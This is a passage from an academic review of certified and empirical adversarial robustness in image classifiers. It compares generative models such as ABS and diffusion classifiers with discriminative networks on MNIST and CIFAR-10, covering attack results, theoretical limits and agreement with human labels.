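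The method is designed for smoothed classifiers in general, so it could in principle work with a diffusion classifier. But its guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, and each calibration image still needs the full procedure. At 28 hours per image, 1,000 ImageNet calibration images would take about three years on one graphics card.

Other researchers use diffusion models without aiming for certificates. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that certified defences, including noised diffusion classifiers, are often slow or do worse under attack than adversarially trained networks. It instead trains a discriminative classifier on generated images and aligns its internal features with those of a diffusion model, which adds no computation at test time. Yagoda (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*,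 trains small classifiers on the features of an unchanged diffusion model. This takes little compute and gives some robustness in attack tests, but accuracy is lower than with the best adversarial training, both on clean images and under attack.

Generative classifiers can also reach high reported figures on photographs without a diffusion model. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report a figure for their Gaussian classes that is 7.5 points above the diffusion classifier's, but it relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant instead of a certificate with a known error probability.

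## Attack experiments: how far the guarantees fall short of the true radius

The smoothed diffusion classifier labels 91.2 per cent of its CIFAR-10 test images correctly but certifies only 70.7 per cent at an L2 radius of 0.5. A successful attack within this radius proves that an uncertified image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that would change the label.

Attack distances therefore shrink as attacks improve. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. Their attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

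### When gradients mislead an attack

Most attacks follow the classifier's gradient. They calculate which small change lowers the margin fastest, take a step in that direction and repeat. If the gradient is zero, erratic or unavailable, the attack fails even when a small change would fool the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose, for example, that the three-pixel classifier from the first section rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before weighting it, with 0.5 rounding up. The image (0.4, 0.5, 0.8) becomes (0, 1, 1) and scores 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the answer is "bright". The score is flat almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But lowering the last two pixels to 0.499 turns the rounded image into (0, 0, 0), which scores −1.5. This change has an L2 length of only 0.30, compared with a robust radius of 0.5 without rounding, so the rounded classifier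 is easier to fool even though it appears immune to gradient attacks.

Attackers can get around this by estimating gradients from a series of trial changes, or by using only the classifier's answers. Schott and colleagues show that the median L2 change needed to fool the best-known adversarially trained MNIST network, by Madry and colleagues, depends heavily on the attack. It was 9.0 for one gradient attack, 4.8 for another, and 1.4 for the boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's answers.

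### ABS and its rivals on MNIST

ABS computes its class scores by searching, so an attacker cannot simply differentiate them. Schott and colleagues concede that this might give the model an unfair advantage. To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need no gradients, and tested ABS on adversarial examples made for other networks. They also designed an attack specifically for ABS, which moves the image towards a rival class's best reconstruction.

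The attack distance for each image is the size of the smallest successful change found by any attack. The table shows the median attack distance and, in brackets, the accuracy in per cent when changes are limited to 1.5 in L2, 0.3 in L-infinity or 12 pixels in L0.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.1% | 1.1 (8) | 0.08 (0) | 9 (19) |
| Plain network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 (3) | 0.34 (64) | 11 (38) |
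| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 (53) | 0.19 (22) | 10 (34) |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 (35) | 0.34 (88) | 4 (0) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 (80) | 0.23 (8) | 22 (78) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 (39) | 0.44 (77) | 36 (82) |

ABS clearly leads in L2, but in L-infinity it does worse than the adversarially trained network and keeps only 8 per cent accuracy at 0.3. Binary ABS has the largest median attack distance in L-infinity. Some of this robustness probably comes from rounding, which removes small changes to MNIST's mostly black or white pixels and gives even a plain network the same median as adversarial training. In L2, both models with rounding have smaller attack distances than the same models without it.

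The ranking in L-infinity also depends on the threshold. The adversarially trained network was trained for a distance of 0.3, and at that threshold it beats Binary ABS by 88 to 77 per cent. Schott and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS.

No single attack was best for every model. For ABS in L2, the median perturbation was 2.4 for the best individual attack, 2.6 for the boundary attack and 2.7 for the custom attack. For Binary ABS, it was 2.6 for the custom attack and 1.4 for a general one, so a custom attack isn't always stronger.

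### Between the bound of 0.690 and the attack distance of 2.3

The median L2 attack distance for ABS is 3.3 times the mean lower bound of 0.690, which assumes that the search for latents succeeds. This ratio compares a median with a mean. Schott and colleagues averaged the bounds to compare them with those of Hein and Andriushchenko, but they could not sensibly average the attack distances because they count a failed attack as an infinite distance.

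The mean still limits the median bound. If half the images have a bound of at least m, the mean is at least m/2, even if the rest are zero. A mean of 0.690 therefore allows a median of at most 1.38, so the median attack distance is at least 1.7 times the median bound. If the bounds have a long upper tail, as exact radii often do, their median is below 0.690 and the ratio is above 3.3.

In L-infinity, the median bound is 0.06 and the median attack distance for ABS is 0.23, a ratio of 3.8. Schott and colleagues do not state which of their two models the bound belongs to. If it belongs to Binary ABS, whose median attack distance is 0.44, the ratio is 7.3.

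A loose bound, weak attacks or both could explain these gaps. The bound is certainly loose for some inputs, as the earlier two-class example showed. It is harder to tell how weak the attacks were. Several different attacks on ABS gave median L2 distances between 2.4 and 2.7, which is mildly reassuring, but they could all have missed the same smaller changes.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built a generative classifier that, by their account, has the same probabilistic structure as ABS but allows exact gradients, so it provides a partial check on the L-infinity figures for ABS. On MNIST, projected gradient descent fooled it at a mean distance of 0.21 and left 5.5 per cent accuracy at 0.3. For ABS, the median distance was 0.23 and accuracy at 0.3 was 8 per cent. The networks differ, but the similar results suggest that missing gradients did not greatly inflate the ABS figures.

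Schott and colleagues released their trained ABS model and invited others to attack it, but not every later comparison did. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) lists ABS next to networks trained against several norms. It copies the ABS accuracies from the original paper and treats them as upper bounds. Tramèr and colleagues left it to readers to test whether their attacks on another generative classifier would also work on ABS.

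ABS was difficult to extend to photographs, and a first version for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of only 54 per cent. The Berkeley thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification* attributes this partly to overly powerful generators, which can produce images unlike any in their training data. Such generators also reduce robustness. If the generator for 7s can produce something close to a 1, the decision boundary moves closer to the real 1s. The thesis reports a remedy that extended robust classification from digits to structured colour images, and studies further remedies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

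### A generative classifier that failed under a better attack

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's most robust classifier, unlike ABS, keeps its encoder at test time and draws ten random latent vectors for each class instead of searching for the best one. Also unlike ABS, it has a second decoder, which predicts the label from the latents. The class score combines this prediction with the reconstruction error and two terms for how plausible the latents are.

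On MNIST at an L-infinity distance of 0.3, projected gradient descent left this classifier with 29.7 per cent accuracy. To test for gradient masking, in which misleading gradients protect a classifier from attack, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tried attacks that do not need access to its gradients. Adversarial examples made on imitation networks left it with 51 or 67 per cent accuracy, depending on how much the attacker knew. An attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores left it with 79 per cent. Because the attacks with exact gradients did better, the researchers judged gradient masking unlikely.

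That conclusion does not follow if all the attacks are weak for a common reason. Tramèr and colleagues found that the scores varied so much between random draws that the MNIST model mislabelled unchanged test images 5 to 10 per cent of the time. A few thousand random changes per image brought its accuracy below 50 per cent. They also found that only one of the score's four terms mattered, the one for the predicted label. When they aimed projected gradient descent at this term and averaged over 100 latent draws instead of ten, accuracy fell below 5 per cent on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

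For MNIST, this was not far below the 4.97 per cent that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had already published for the same model under another of their gradient attacks, which adds momentum to the steps.

The finding about the four terms also makes this less clearly a test of generative classification. The reconstruction error hardly differed between classes, so the decision came mainly from a network that predicts labels from latents, much as a discriminative classifier does. ABS has no such network and picks the class mainly by reconstruction error.

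The defence also included a detector that rejects images with unusual class probabilities. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had attacked the classifier and detector together. Detection fell but accuracy rose, so they concluded that their attack could not beat both. Tramèr and colleagues beat both on every CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-10 model classifies features from VGG-16, a discriminative network, rather than raw pixels. Their attack changed the image until these features resembled those of an image from another class, so the generative part and the detector received features that looked normal for the wrong class. On MNIST, attacks on both the classifier and the detector succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and every time once the random draws were fixed.

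Tramèr and colleagues contacted the groups behind all thirteen defences before publication. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues do not name the one that did not reply. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had written that they did not claim robustness against all possible attacks.

Newer designs still combine the two kinds of network in this order. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (2024) puts a generative classifier on top of a pretrained discriminative feature extractor and claims superior robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. A feature-matching attack would be an obvious test of this claim.

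### When the likelihood does not reveal the attack

A generative classifier can also reject images that have a low likelihood under every class. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested this with flow models, which calculate an image's exact likelihood instead of an ELBO. The version below had a clean accuracy of 99.0 per cent on MNIST and 83.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change an image by up to 1.5 in L2 on MNIST and 33/255 (0.13) on CIFAR-10. "Adapted" attacks also tried to avoid detection.

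| Attack | MNIST: fooled | MNIST: fooled and undetected | CIFAR-10: fooled | CIFAR-10: fooled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Boundary | 82% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted | 100% | 17% | 99% | 6% |
| Boundary, adapted | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without the detector, the flow model is no more robust on MNIST than a plain discriminative network. At an L2 distance of 1.5, its accuracy under attack is zero, compared with 8 per cent for the plain network and 80 per cent for ABS. Both ABS and the flow model are generative, so ABS's large attack distances must come from something more specific, such as the way it compares the image with a limited set of reconstructions.

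The MNIST column also shows that a failed attack proves little. The adapted boundary attack never succeeded, although the ordinary one got past the detector on 43 per cent of the images. On CIFAR-10 the adapted attack always succeeded. Fetaya and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the images that lie between two classes. A blend of two MNIST digits has a much lower likelihood than a real digit, so the detector rejects the images between them, whereas a blend of two CIFAR-10 photographs has a higher likelihood than either original.

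Another weakness of likelihood-based detectors is that they cannot detect when an image has been paired with the wrong label. A ten-class classifier assigns 99.999 per cent probability to the right class when that class's log-likelihood exceeds each of the others by about 14. (Fetaya and colleagues give about 6, which is correct for base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods of whole images are in the thousands and vary by far more than 14 from one image to the next, which hides the difference between a right and a wrong label.

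Fetaya and colleagues also prove that a near-perfect generative model can still be easy to fool. Their construction works as follows, here with 784 dimensions and an attacker who may move a point by 0.05:

1. Almost all of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.05. A small share, 0.1 per cent, lies inside the ball of radius 1.
2. Almost all of class B lies far away, between radius 2 and radius 3. An even smaller share, 0.001 per cent, lies inside the same ball.
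3. Inside the ball, class A is therefore 100 times as likely as class B, and the right answer there is A.
4. The model is perfect for class B, but spreads class A evenly over everything within radius 1.05. The larger ball has about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the volume of the smaller one, so the model puts almost none of class A inside radius 1 and answers B there with great confidence.
5. Nearly every point of class A is in the shell, at most 0.05 from the inner ball. Moving it inward changes the answer to B, and its likelihood under the model rises, so a detector for improbable inputs won't notice.

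Nearly half of all data points are vulnerable in this way. Yet the KL divergence from the data to the model, a standard measure of how badly the model fits, is only about 0.015, because the misjudged region contains so little data. So a good fit alone cannot guarantee robustness. Certificates for single inputs remain valid, but their radius could not exceed 0.05 for points in the shell.

### Attacks on diffusion classifiers

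Diffusion classifiers have performed well in their designers' own attack tests. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) builds one from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a public image generator, and tests it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Without extra training, it reports accuracies of 79.5 per cent under L-infinity attacks and 81.2 per cent under L2 attacks. Training raised the L2 figure to 86.1 per cent. JEM, an older generative model, was only 10.1 per cent accurate under AutoAttack.

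These figures are upper bounds, and stronger attacks could well lower them. The classifier's scores depend on random noise, and their gradients take a great deal of computation. If each classification takes 1,000 runs of the network, an attack with 100 steps takes 100,000 runs, each followed by a gradient calculation. Averaging out the noise would multiply that number. An attacker who saves time by using fewer noise levels or an approximate gradient may fail only because of that shortcut.

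This has already happened with diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how randomness and the computation needed for full gradients make such systems particularly hard to test. It cites later evaluations in which accuracy under attack was lower than originally claimed, at 45.8 per cent in one of them. Diffusion classifiers have no separate discriminative network for an attacker to exploit, but they are hard to test for the same two reasons.

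For the ordinary diffusion classifier, the certificates are much smaller than the attack distances. Its mean certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.156, which Chen and colleagues call significantly lower than the upper bound from the adaptive attacks in their earlier paper, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. Much of the gap probably comes from the theorem's overly conservative limit on the slopes. The larger certificates from randomized smoothing apply to a different classifier, so they cannot be compared with these attack distances.

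*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under attack, rely on adversarial training. These models are discriminative networks that outsiders have attacked for years, so their measured accuracy is more dependable than that of a new defence tested mainly by its designers.

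### The gap for discriminative classifiers

On MNIST, discriminative networks trained to suit their bounds have the smallest gaps. The table lists the ratios of attack distance to certified radius from the studies discussed so far.

| Classifier and proof | Norm | Attack distance / certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel methods, local gradient bound | L2 | 33 to 69 |
| ABS, distance to reconstructions | L2 | about 3.3 (median / mean) |
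| ABS, distance to reconstructions | L-infinity | 3.8, or 7.3 if the bound is for Binary ABS |
| Networks with ordinary or adversarial training, linear relaxation | L-infinity | 1.5 to 5 |
| Certifiably trained networks, linear relaxation | L-infinity | below 1.5 |

The L-infinity rows are more informative than the kernel-method row, whose bound is especially loose. The ABS ratio of 3.8 is within the range for networks trained without regard to the proof, and at least 2.5 times the ratio for certifiably trained networks. However, the network ratios are medians over only ten images, and the attacks differed.

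Complete verification can remove most of the gap between the certified radius and the true radius for small networks. Voráček and Hein's exact method removes it entirely for nearest-prototype classifiers with L2 distance, which are closely related to generative classifiers.

There is also a direct measurement of this gap for randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier on images that it classified correctly and certified at some radius R. They found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17 per cent of the images and within 2R for 53 per cent, so for those 53 per cent the robust radius was less than twice the certified radius. For the rest, a stronger attack might have succeeded within 2R, or the robust radius might be at least that large.

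Where there are no attack results, clean accuracy minus certified accuracy gives a cruder limit on the share of images that are robust but lack a certificate. The following figures for CIFAR-10 use L2 radii:

| Classifier | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz constant of 1 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 24.1 points |
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz constant of 1 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9 points |
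| One-step denoising, then a fine-tuned network | 0.5 | 91.2% | 65.5% | 25.7 points |
| Smoothed diffusion classifier | 0.5 | 91.2% | 70.7% | 20.5 points |

The last two classifiers have the same clean accuracy and use the same smoothing theorem, but the generative one leaves about five points less unexplained. The diffusion classifier's standard error is about two points, so this is modest evidence of an advantage. LipNeXt leaves more unexplained at a smaller radius, although some of those images may actually be vulnerable.

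On MNIST in L-infinity, certifiably trained discriminative networks have a smaller gap than ABS. On CIFAR-10 in L2, the smoothed classifiers of both families have similar gaps. None of these studies measured certified radii and attack distances for both families on the same images in the same norm. Schott and colleagues came closest. They ran the same set of attacks on generative and discriminative classifiers, but calculated lower bounds only for their own models.

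## What a larger guarantee costs in accuracy and in agreement with people

A certified radius can't exceed the robust radius, so any limit on robust radii also limits certified radii. Several theorems set such limits for all classifiers, discriminative or generative, using assumptions only about the data.

### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator g turns a list z of d independent standard normal latents into an image. In the simplest case, g has Lipschitz constant L, so moving the latents by t moves the image by at most Lt.

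Suppose a classifier gives each of two answers for half of the images. The share of images with a robust radius of at most η is then at least 2Φ(η/L) − 1. The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier's answers divide the latent space into two regions, each with a probability of 1/2.
2. Enlarge one region by a distance t in every direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no region of a given probability gains less from this than a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. The enlarged region therefore has a probability of at least Φ(t).
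3. At least Φ(t) − 1/2 of the probability thus lies outside the region but within t of it. The same holds for the other region, which gives 2Φ(t) − 1 in total.
4. For these latents, a move of at most t changes the answer, and the image moves by at most Lt. Setting t = η/L gives the result.

Half of all images therefore have a robust radius of at most 0.67L, and 95 per cent have one of at most 2L. The limit falls as the number of classes grows. When classes are equally common, half of the images have a radius of at most 0.36L with ten classes and 0.20L with 1,000.

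Whether 0.67L is a small change depends on the number of latents, d. If images are on average as long as their latent vectors, their L2 length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 0.67 is 6.7 per cent of an image's length for 100 latents and 0.67 per cent for 10,000.

The two-class limit is exact if the decision boundary is a plane in the latent space and the generator preserves distances. Other boundaries can be much less robust. If the two classes form a checkerboard of unit cubes in 100 dimensions, a latent change of 0.05 can change the answer for at least 99 per cent of points, compared with 4 per cent for a plane.

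Choosing a different kind of classifier doesn't help against such changes. If there are ten equally common classes, and a generative and a discriminative classifier disagree on 1 per cent of images, then for each of at least 81 per cent of images, the same change of length 2L or less alters both classifiers' answers.

A generative model can still help a classifier get close to the limit. Fawzi and colleagues replace the input with the nearest image the generator can make, then classify that image. If someone changes a generated image x by δ, the nearest generated image is at most ‖δ‖ from the altered input, because x itself is a candidate, and so at most 2‖δ‖ from x. If every generated image that gets a different answer is at least r from x, any change to x that alters the answer must therefore have length at least r/2. This argument holds only if the search finds the nearest generated image,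 and ABS relies on a similar search.

The limit may not apply to the kind of data ABS assumes. Fawzi and colleagues point out that separate generators for each class amount to a single generator that isn't smooth, since switching class can change the image abruptly. If the classes are far apart, robust radii can be large.

For an estimate on real data, they trained a generator with 100 latents on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and another on CIFAR-10. The table shows the change that is enough to alter the answer for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of an image's typical length:

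| Data and classifier | Test error | Theoretical limit | Found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network | 11% | 36% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, large residual network | 4.2% | 36% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 3.9% | 10% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with adversarial training | 16.0% | 10% | 0.2% |

Adversarial training increased the attack distance tenfold but raised the error by 12 percentage points, and the distance was still only a fiftieth of the theorem's limit. If the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image are around 0.5, a tenth of the image's L2 norm is about 2.8, which is larger than the radii that current methods certify on this data set. The theorem therefore does not explain why current certificates are small. The limits are estimates, because they rely on a measured smoothness and on a generator that only approximates the real images.

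### Classes that lie close together

The distance between classes sets another limit. Suppose an attacker can move an image by up to ε, and a picture of a cat is at most 2ε from a picture of a dog. The attacker can move either picture to the midpoint, where the classifier can give only one answer, so it misclassifies at least one of the two.

To find the limit for a whole data set, we pair as much of one class as possible with the other. This is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. If the two classes are equally common and a share m of each can be paired, every classifier has an error of at least m/2 under attack. Pydi and Jog express the lowest possible error in terms of optimal transport.

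Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the classes are normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best classifier puts its threshold at 0 and has an error of 2.3 per cent. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.5, no classifier can have an error below 15.9 per cent. If the attacker can move them by 1, the lowest possible error is 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

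A few mistakes on clean data can also limit a classifier's robustness. Suppose one class is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of it. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the class lies within 2.33 of a mislabelled point, although a typical point is about 55 from the centre. Reducing the error to one in a million increases the 2.33 only to 4.75. Dohmatob extends this kind of argument to other distributions. Emmanouilidis and colleagues cite his work as evidence that certification is inherently difficult without assumptions about the data.

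They also describe a positive result by Pal and colleagues. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's region. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest region then misclassifies at most a share δ + γ of images under changes of size up to ε. This holds because an image in its own region and more than 2ε from all others is still closest to its own region after such a change. The argument is the (d − r)/2 argument from the ABS certificate with r = 0.

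For Gaussian classes, Emmanouilidis and colleagues use ellipsoids as the regions. In one dimension, let the means be 0 and 6, the standard deviations 1, and each region the points within 2 of its mean. A region misses 4.6 per cent of its class, and only 0.1 per cent of the class comes within 1 of the other region. The error against changes of 0.5 is therefore at most 4.7 per cent. The actual error is 0.6 per cent, so this guarantee is also loose. (The printed condition on δ has its inequality reversed, since the region must contain at least 1 − δ of the class.)

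### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy can conflict. In a version of their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label for 95 per cent of inputs. Each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 can reverse all the weak means, and the average is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any change below 1, but its clean accuracy is 95 per cent, almost five percentage points lower than that of the classifier that averages the weak features.

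The conflict between accuracy and robustness arises because a change of 0.06 makes the weak features of one class look like those of the other. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the nearest-region classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs or on inputs changed by up to ε. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists when classes are well separated, but training may not find it from a limited number of images.

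Béthune and colleagues point out that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can represent any decision boundary. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the constant 1 without changing any decisions, so the constraint itself does not reduce accuracy. The division doesn't enlarge the certified radius either, because it shrinks the margins by the same factor. Any loss of accuracy comes from training for margins large enough to certify a chosen radius. LipNeXt's drop in clean accuracy at larger radii therefore reflects one network and training method, and does not prove that every accurate classifier must have small radii.

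### The accuracy gap of generative classifiers

A generative classifier can lose accuracy even when it isn't trained for a particular radius. In an extreme case, the early version of ABS had 54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Schott and colleagues had more success with the two-class task of telling aeroplanes from cars. ABS had a clean accuracy of 89.7 per cent and a median L2 attack distance of 2.5, compared with 97.1 per cent and 0.8 for a plain network.

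ABS thus made about three and a half times as many errors as the plain network, but attacks had to change images about three times as much to fool it. A plain network is a weak baseline, because adversarial training also increases attack distances and lowers accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a generative classifier gains more robustness for the accuracy it loses than a discriminative one does.

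Modelling every pixel can reduce accuracy because most of an image's detail has little to do with its class. A model trained for likelihood has to describe background that a discriminative network can learn to ignore, such as the sky behind an aeroplane or the texture of the road under a car. The likelihood adds up evidence from all the pixels, so small errors can together outweigh the evidence from the object. Suppose the object favours the correct class by 10 units of log-likelihood, and the two class models also differ by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 at each of the 3,072 colour values. The total error then has a standard deviation of about 11, and the classifier picks the wrong class about 18 per cent of the time.

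In diffusion classifiers, the ELBO weights strongly favour light noise, where the task is to reproduce fine detail. Replacing them with the training weights, without changing the network, more than doubled accuracy on CIFAR-10, so much of the lost accuracy came from the ELBO weights.

The accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 is now much smaller. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the best clean accuracy of any classifier at about 100 per cent, roughly five points above the diffusion classifier's. In 2026, Emmanouilidis and colleagues reached 90.1 per cent with Gaussian classes in feature space, where the pretrained network can discard irrelevant detail before the generative model processes the image.

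### Images that change class inside the ball

Certified accuracy assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the certified ball. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on MNIST. Both studies changed images slightly so that people saw a different digit, then checked whether classifiers changed their answers too. If a classifier keeps its old answer, the changed image is an invariance-based adversarial example.

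To alter an 8, for instance, the program searched the training images of other digits. It shifted, sheared and resized them, rotated them by up to 20 degrees, and picked the version closest to the 8. For L0, it divided the differing pixels into clusters and copied only the clusters that seemed necessary. The successful images differed from the originals by a median of 25 pixels. For L-infinity, the program moved each pixel's value towards the other digit's by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand.

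Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Change | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

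The 55 per cent figure probably does not follow the 70 per cent rule. The text of the 2019 paper reports 48 images with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without agreement, a total of 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for the smaller automatic L-infinity change. The higher figures may come from counting the most common answer, which both papers use to select images for the tests on classifiers. Even with the lower figures, the true class often changes at these distances.

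Both versions of ABS were among the classifiers tested. This table from the 2020 study shows how often each classifier agreed with people on the images that had changed class:

| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained for L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
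| Adversarially trained for L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The plain network agreed with people more often than any of the robust classifiers, including both generative ones. But the comparison uses few images. At an L-infinity distance of 0.3, only 21 images had changed class, so one image changes the agreement rate by about five percentage points.

The comparison with the plain network is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the claim that ABS is worse depends on the later study. In the 2019 paper, ABS scored the same 58 per cent on L0 images, but the plain network scored only 54 per cent. Both scored zero at an L-infinity distance of 0.3.

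Rounding explains some of the poor results for Binary ABS. Jacobsen and colleagues show that an image of a 1 and an altered image that people read as a 4 can become identical when every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1. A grey stroke with a brightness of 0.45 is clearly visible on a black background, but rounding erases it, so the classifier cannot tell the two images apart.

These images do not break the ABS certificates, whose median L-infinity bound is 0.06, far below the 0.3 and 0.4 used here. But they expose a problem with a discriminative network from 2019 that was trained using bounds on its outputs. The network has a proven accuracy of 87 per cent on the MNIST test set for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96 per cent of all 100 automatically altered images at that distance, but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. It agreed with people on 12 per cent of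 the 50 images edited by hand. The proof is correct, but for many of these images it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

### When a radius is too large

A larger certified radius is better only until it reaches images whose true class is different. Suppose an image has two pixels, and people call it bright whenever the first is above 0.5. For the image (0.7, 0.5), an L2 certificate of 0.3 is too large, because it covers (0.45, 0.5), which people would call dark. A radius of 0.2 avoids this mistake but leaves out (0.7, 0.9), which is still bright. No L2 radius around this image covers every bright image without also covering dark ones, because people judge brightness by the first pixel alone.

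A better distance measure would solve the problem in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes is as hard as the classification task.

On MNIST, some classifiers seem too robust for some images. Binary ABS has a median L0 attack distance of 36 pixels, but successful attempts to change an image's true class altered a median of only 25. That median excludes images where the method failed, so other digits may need more changes. Still, no fixed L0 radius near 36 would suit the whole data set.

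Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand larger L-infinity changes agreed less with people on the altered images. Even a network trained for a distance of 0.2 did worse than a plain one on images altered by 0.3 or more. Rotating and shifting the training images improved agreement, but networks trained for large distances still did worse than a plain network.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of error, because a data set can contain shortcuts. Suppose the true label is the sign of a feature that equals +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but matches it for 99 per cent of the images in a tidy data set. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99 per cent accuracy there, even against changes of up to 0.99. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label without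 changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that MNIST contains similar shortcuts, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify 8s.

Certificates for photographs are mostly too small for this to matter yet. In one ImageNet example, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while the ImageNet certified radii discussed so far go up to 3. Small objects may be an exception, because covering them takes a smaller change. Smaller changes can also be enough in L-infinity. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and another in which 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain.

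Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of the same problem with standard attacks on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy under L-infinity attacks was barely above 70 per cent, and they predict that it will level off at about 90 per cent as models and training sets grow. In a small study, they showed people images that had fooled their best model. They estimate from the results that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. If so, a classifier that kept the original label on nearly every attacked image would be wrong on some images that are usually scored as correct.

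### Whether ABS makes mistakes where people hesitate

Schott and colleagues claim that the adversarial images for ABS look ambiguous to people. If so, ABS's label changes roughly where a person would start to hesitate. But in the experiments with altered digits, ABS and people gave different labels to 42 per cent of the L0 images that had changed class. Where ABS kept the old label, people already saw a different digit, which counts against the claim for those images.

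Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) provide evidence in favour of ABS in *Controversial stimuli*. They started from random noise and adjusted the image until two classifiers confidently saw different digits in it. If one classifier gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1, and the other gives 0.05 to 7 and 0.8 to 3, the image's score is the lowest of 0.9, 1 − 0.1, 1 − 0.05 and 0.8, which is 0.8. Images needed a score of at least 0.75 to count as controversial enough. At least one of the two classifiers must be wrong about such an image, so human judgements can help decide between them.

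The experiment compared nine MNIST classifiers, including ABS, plain networks and adversarially trained ones. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they estimated the probability that each of the ten digits was present, and they could give all ten a probability of zero. ABS predicted these ratings best. Images made for ABS and a discriminative classifier almost always looked to people like the digit that ABS predicted. Images made for two discriminative classifiers often didn't look like any digit.

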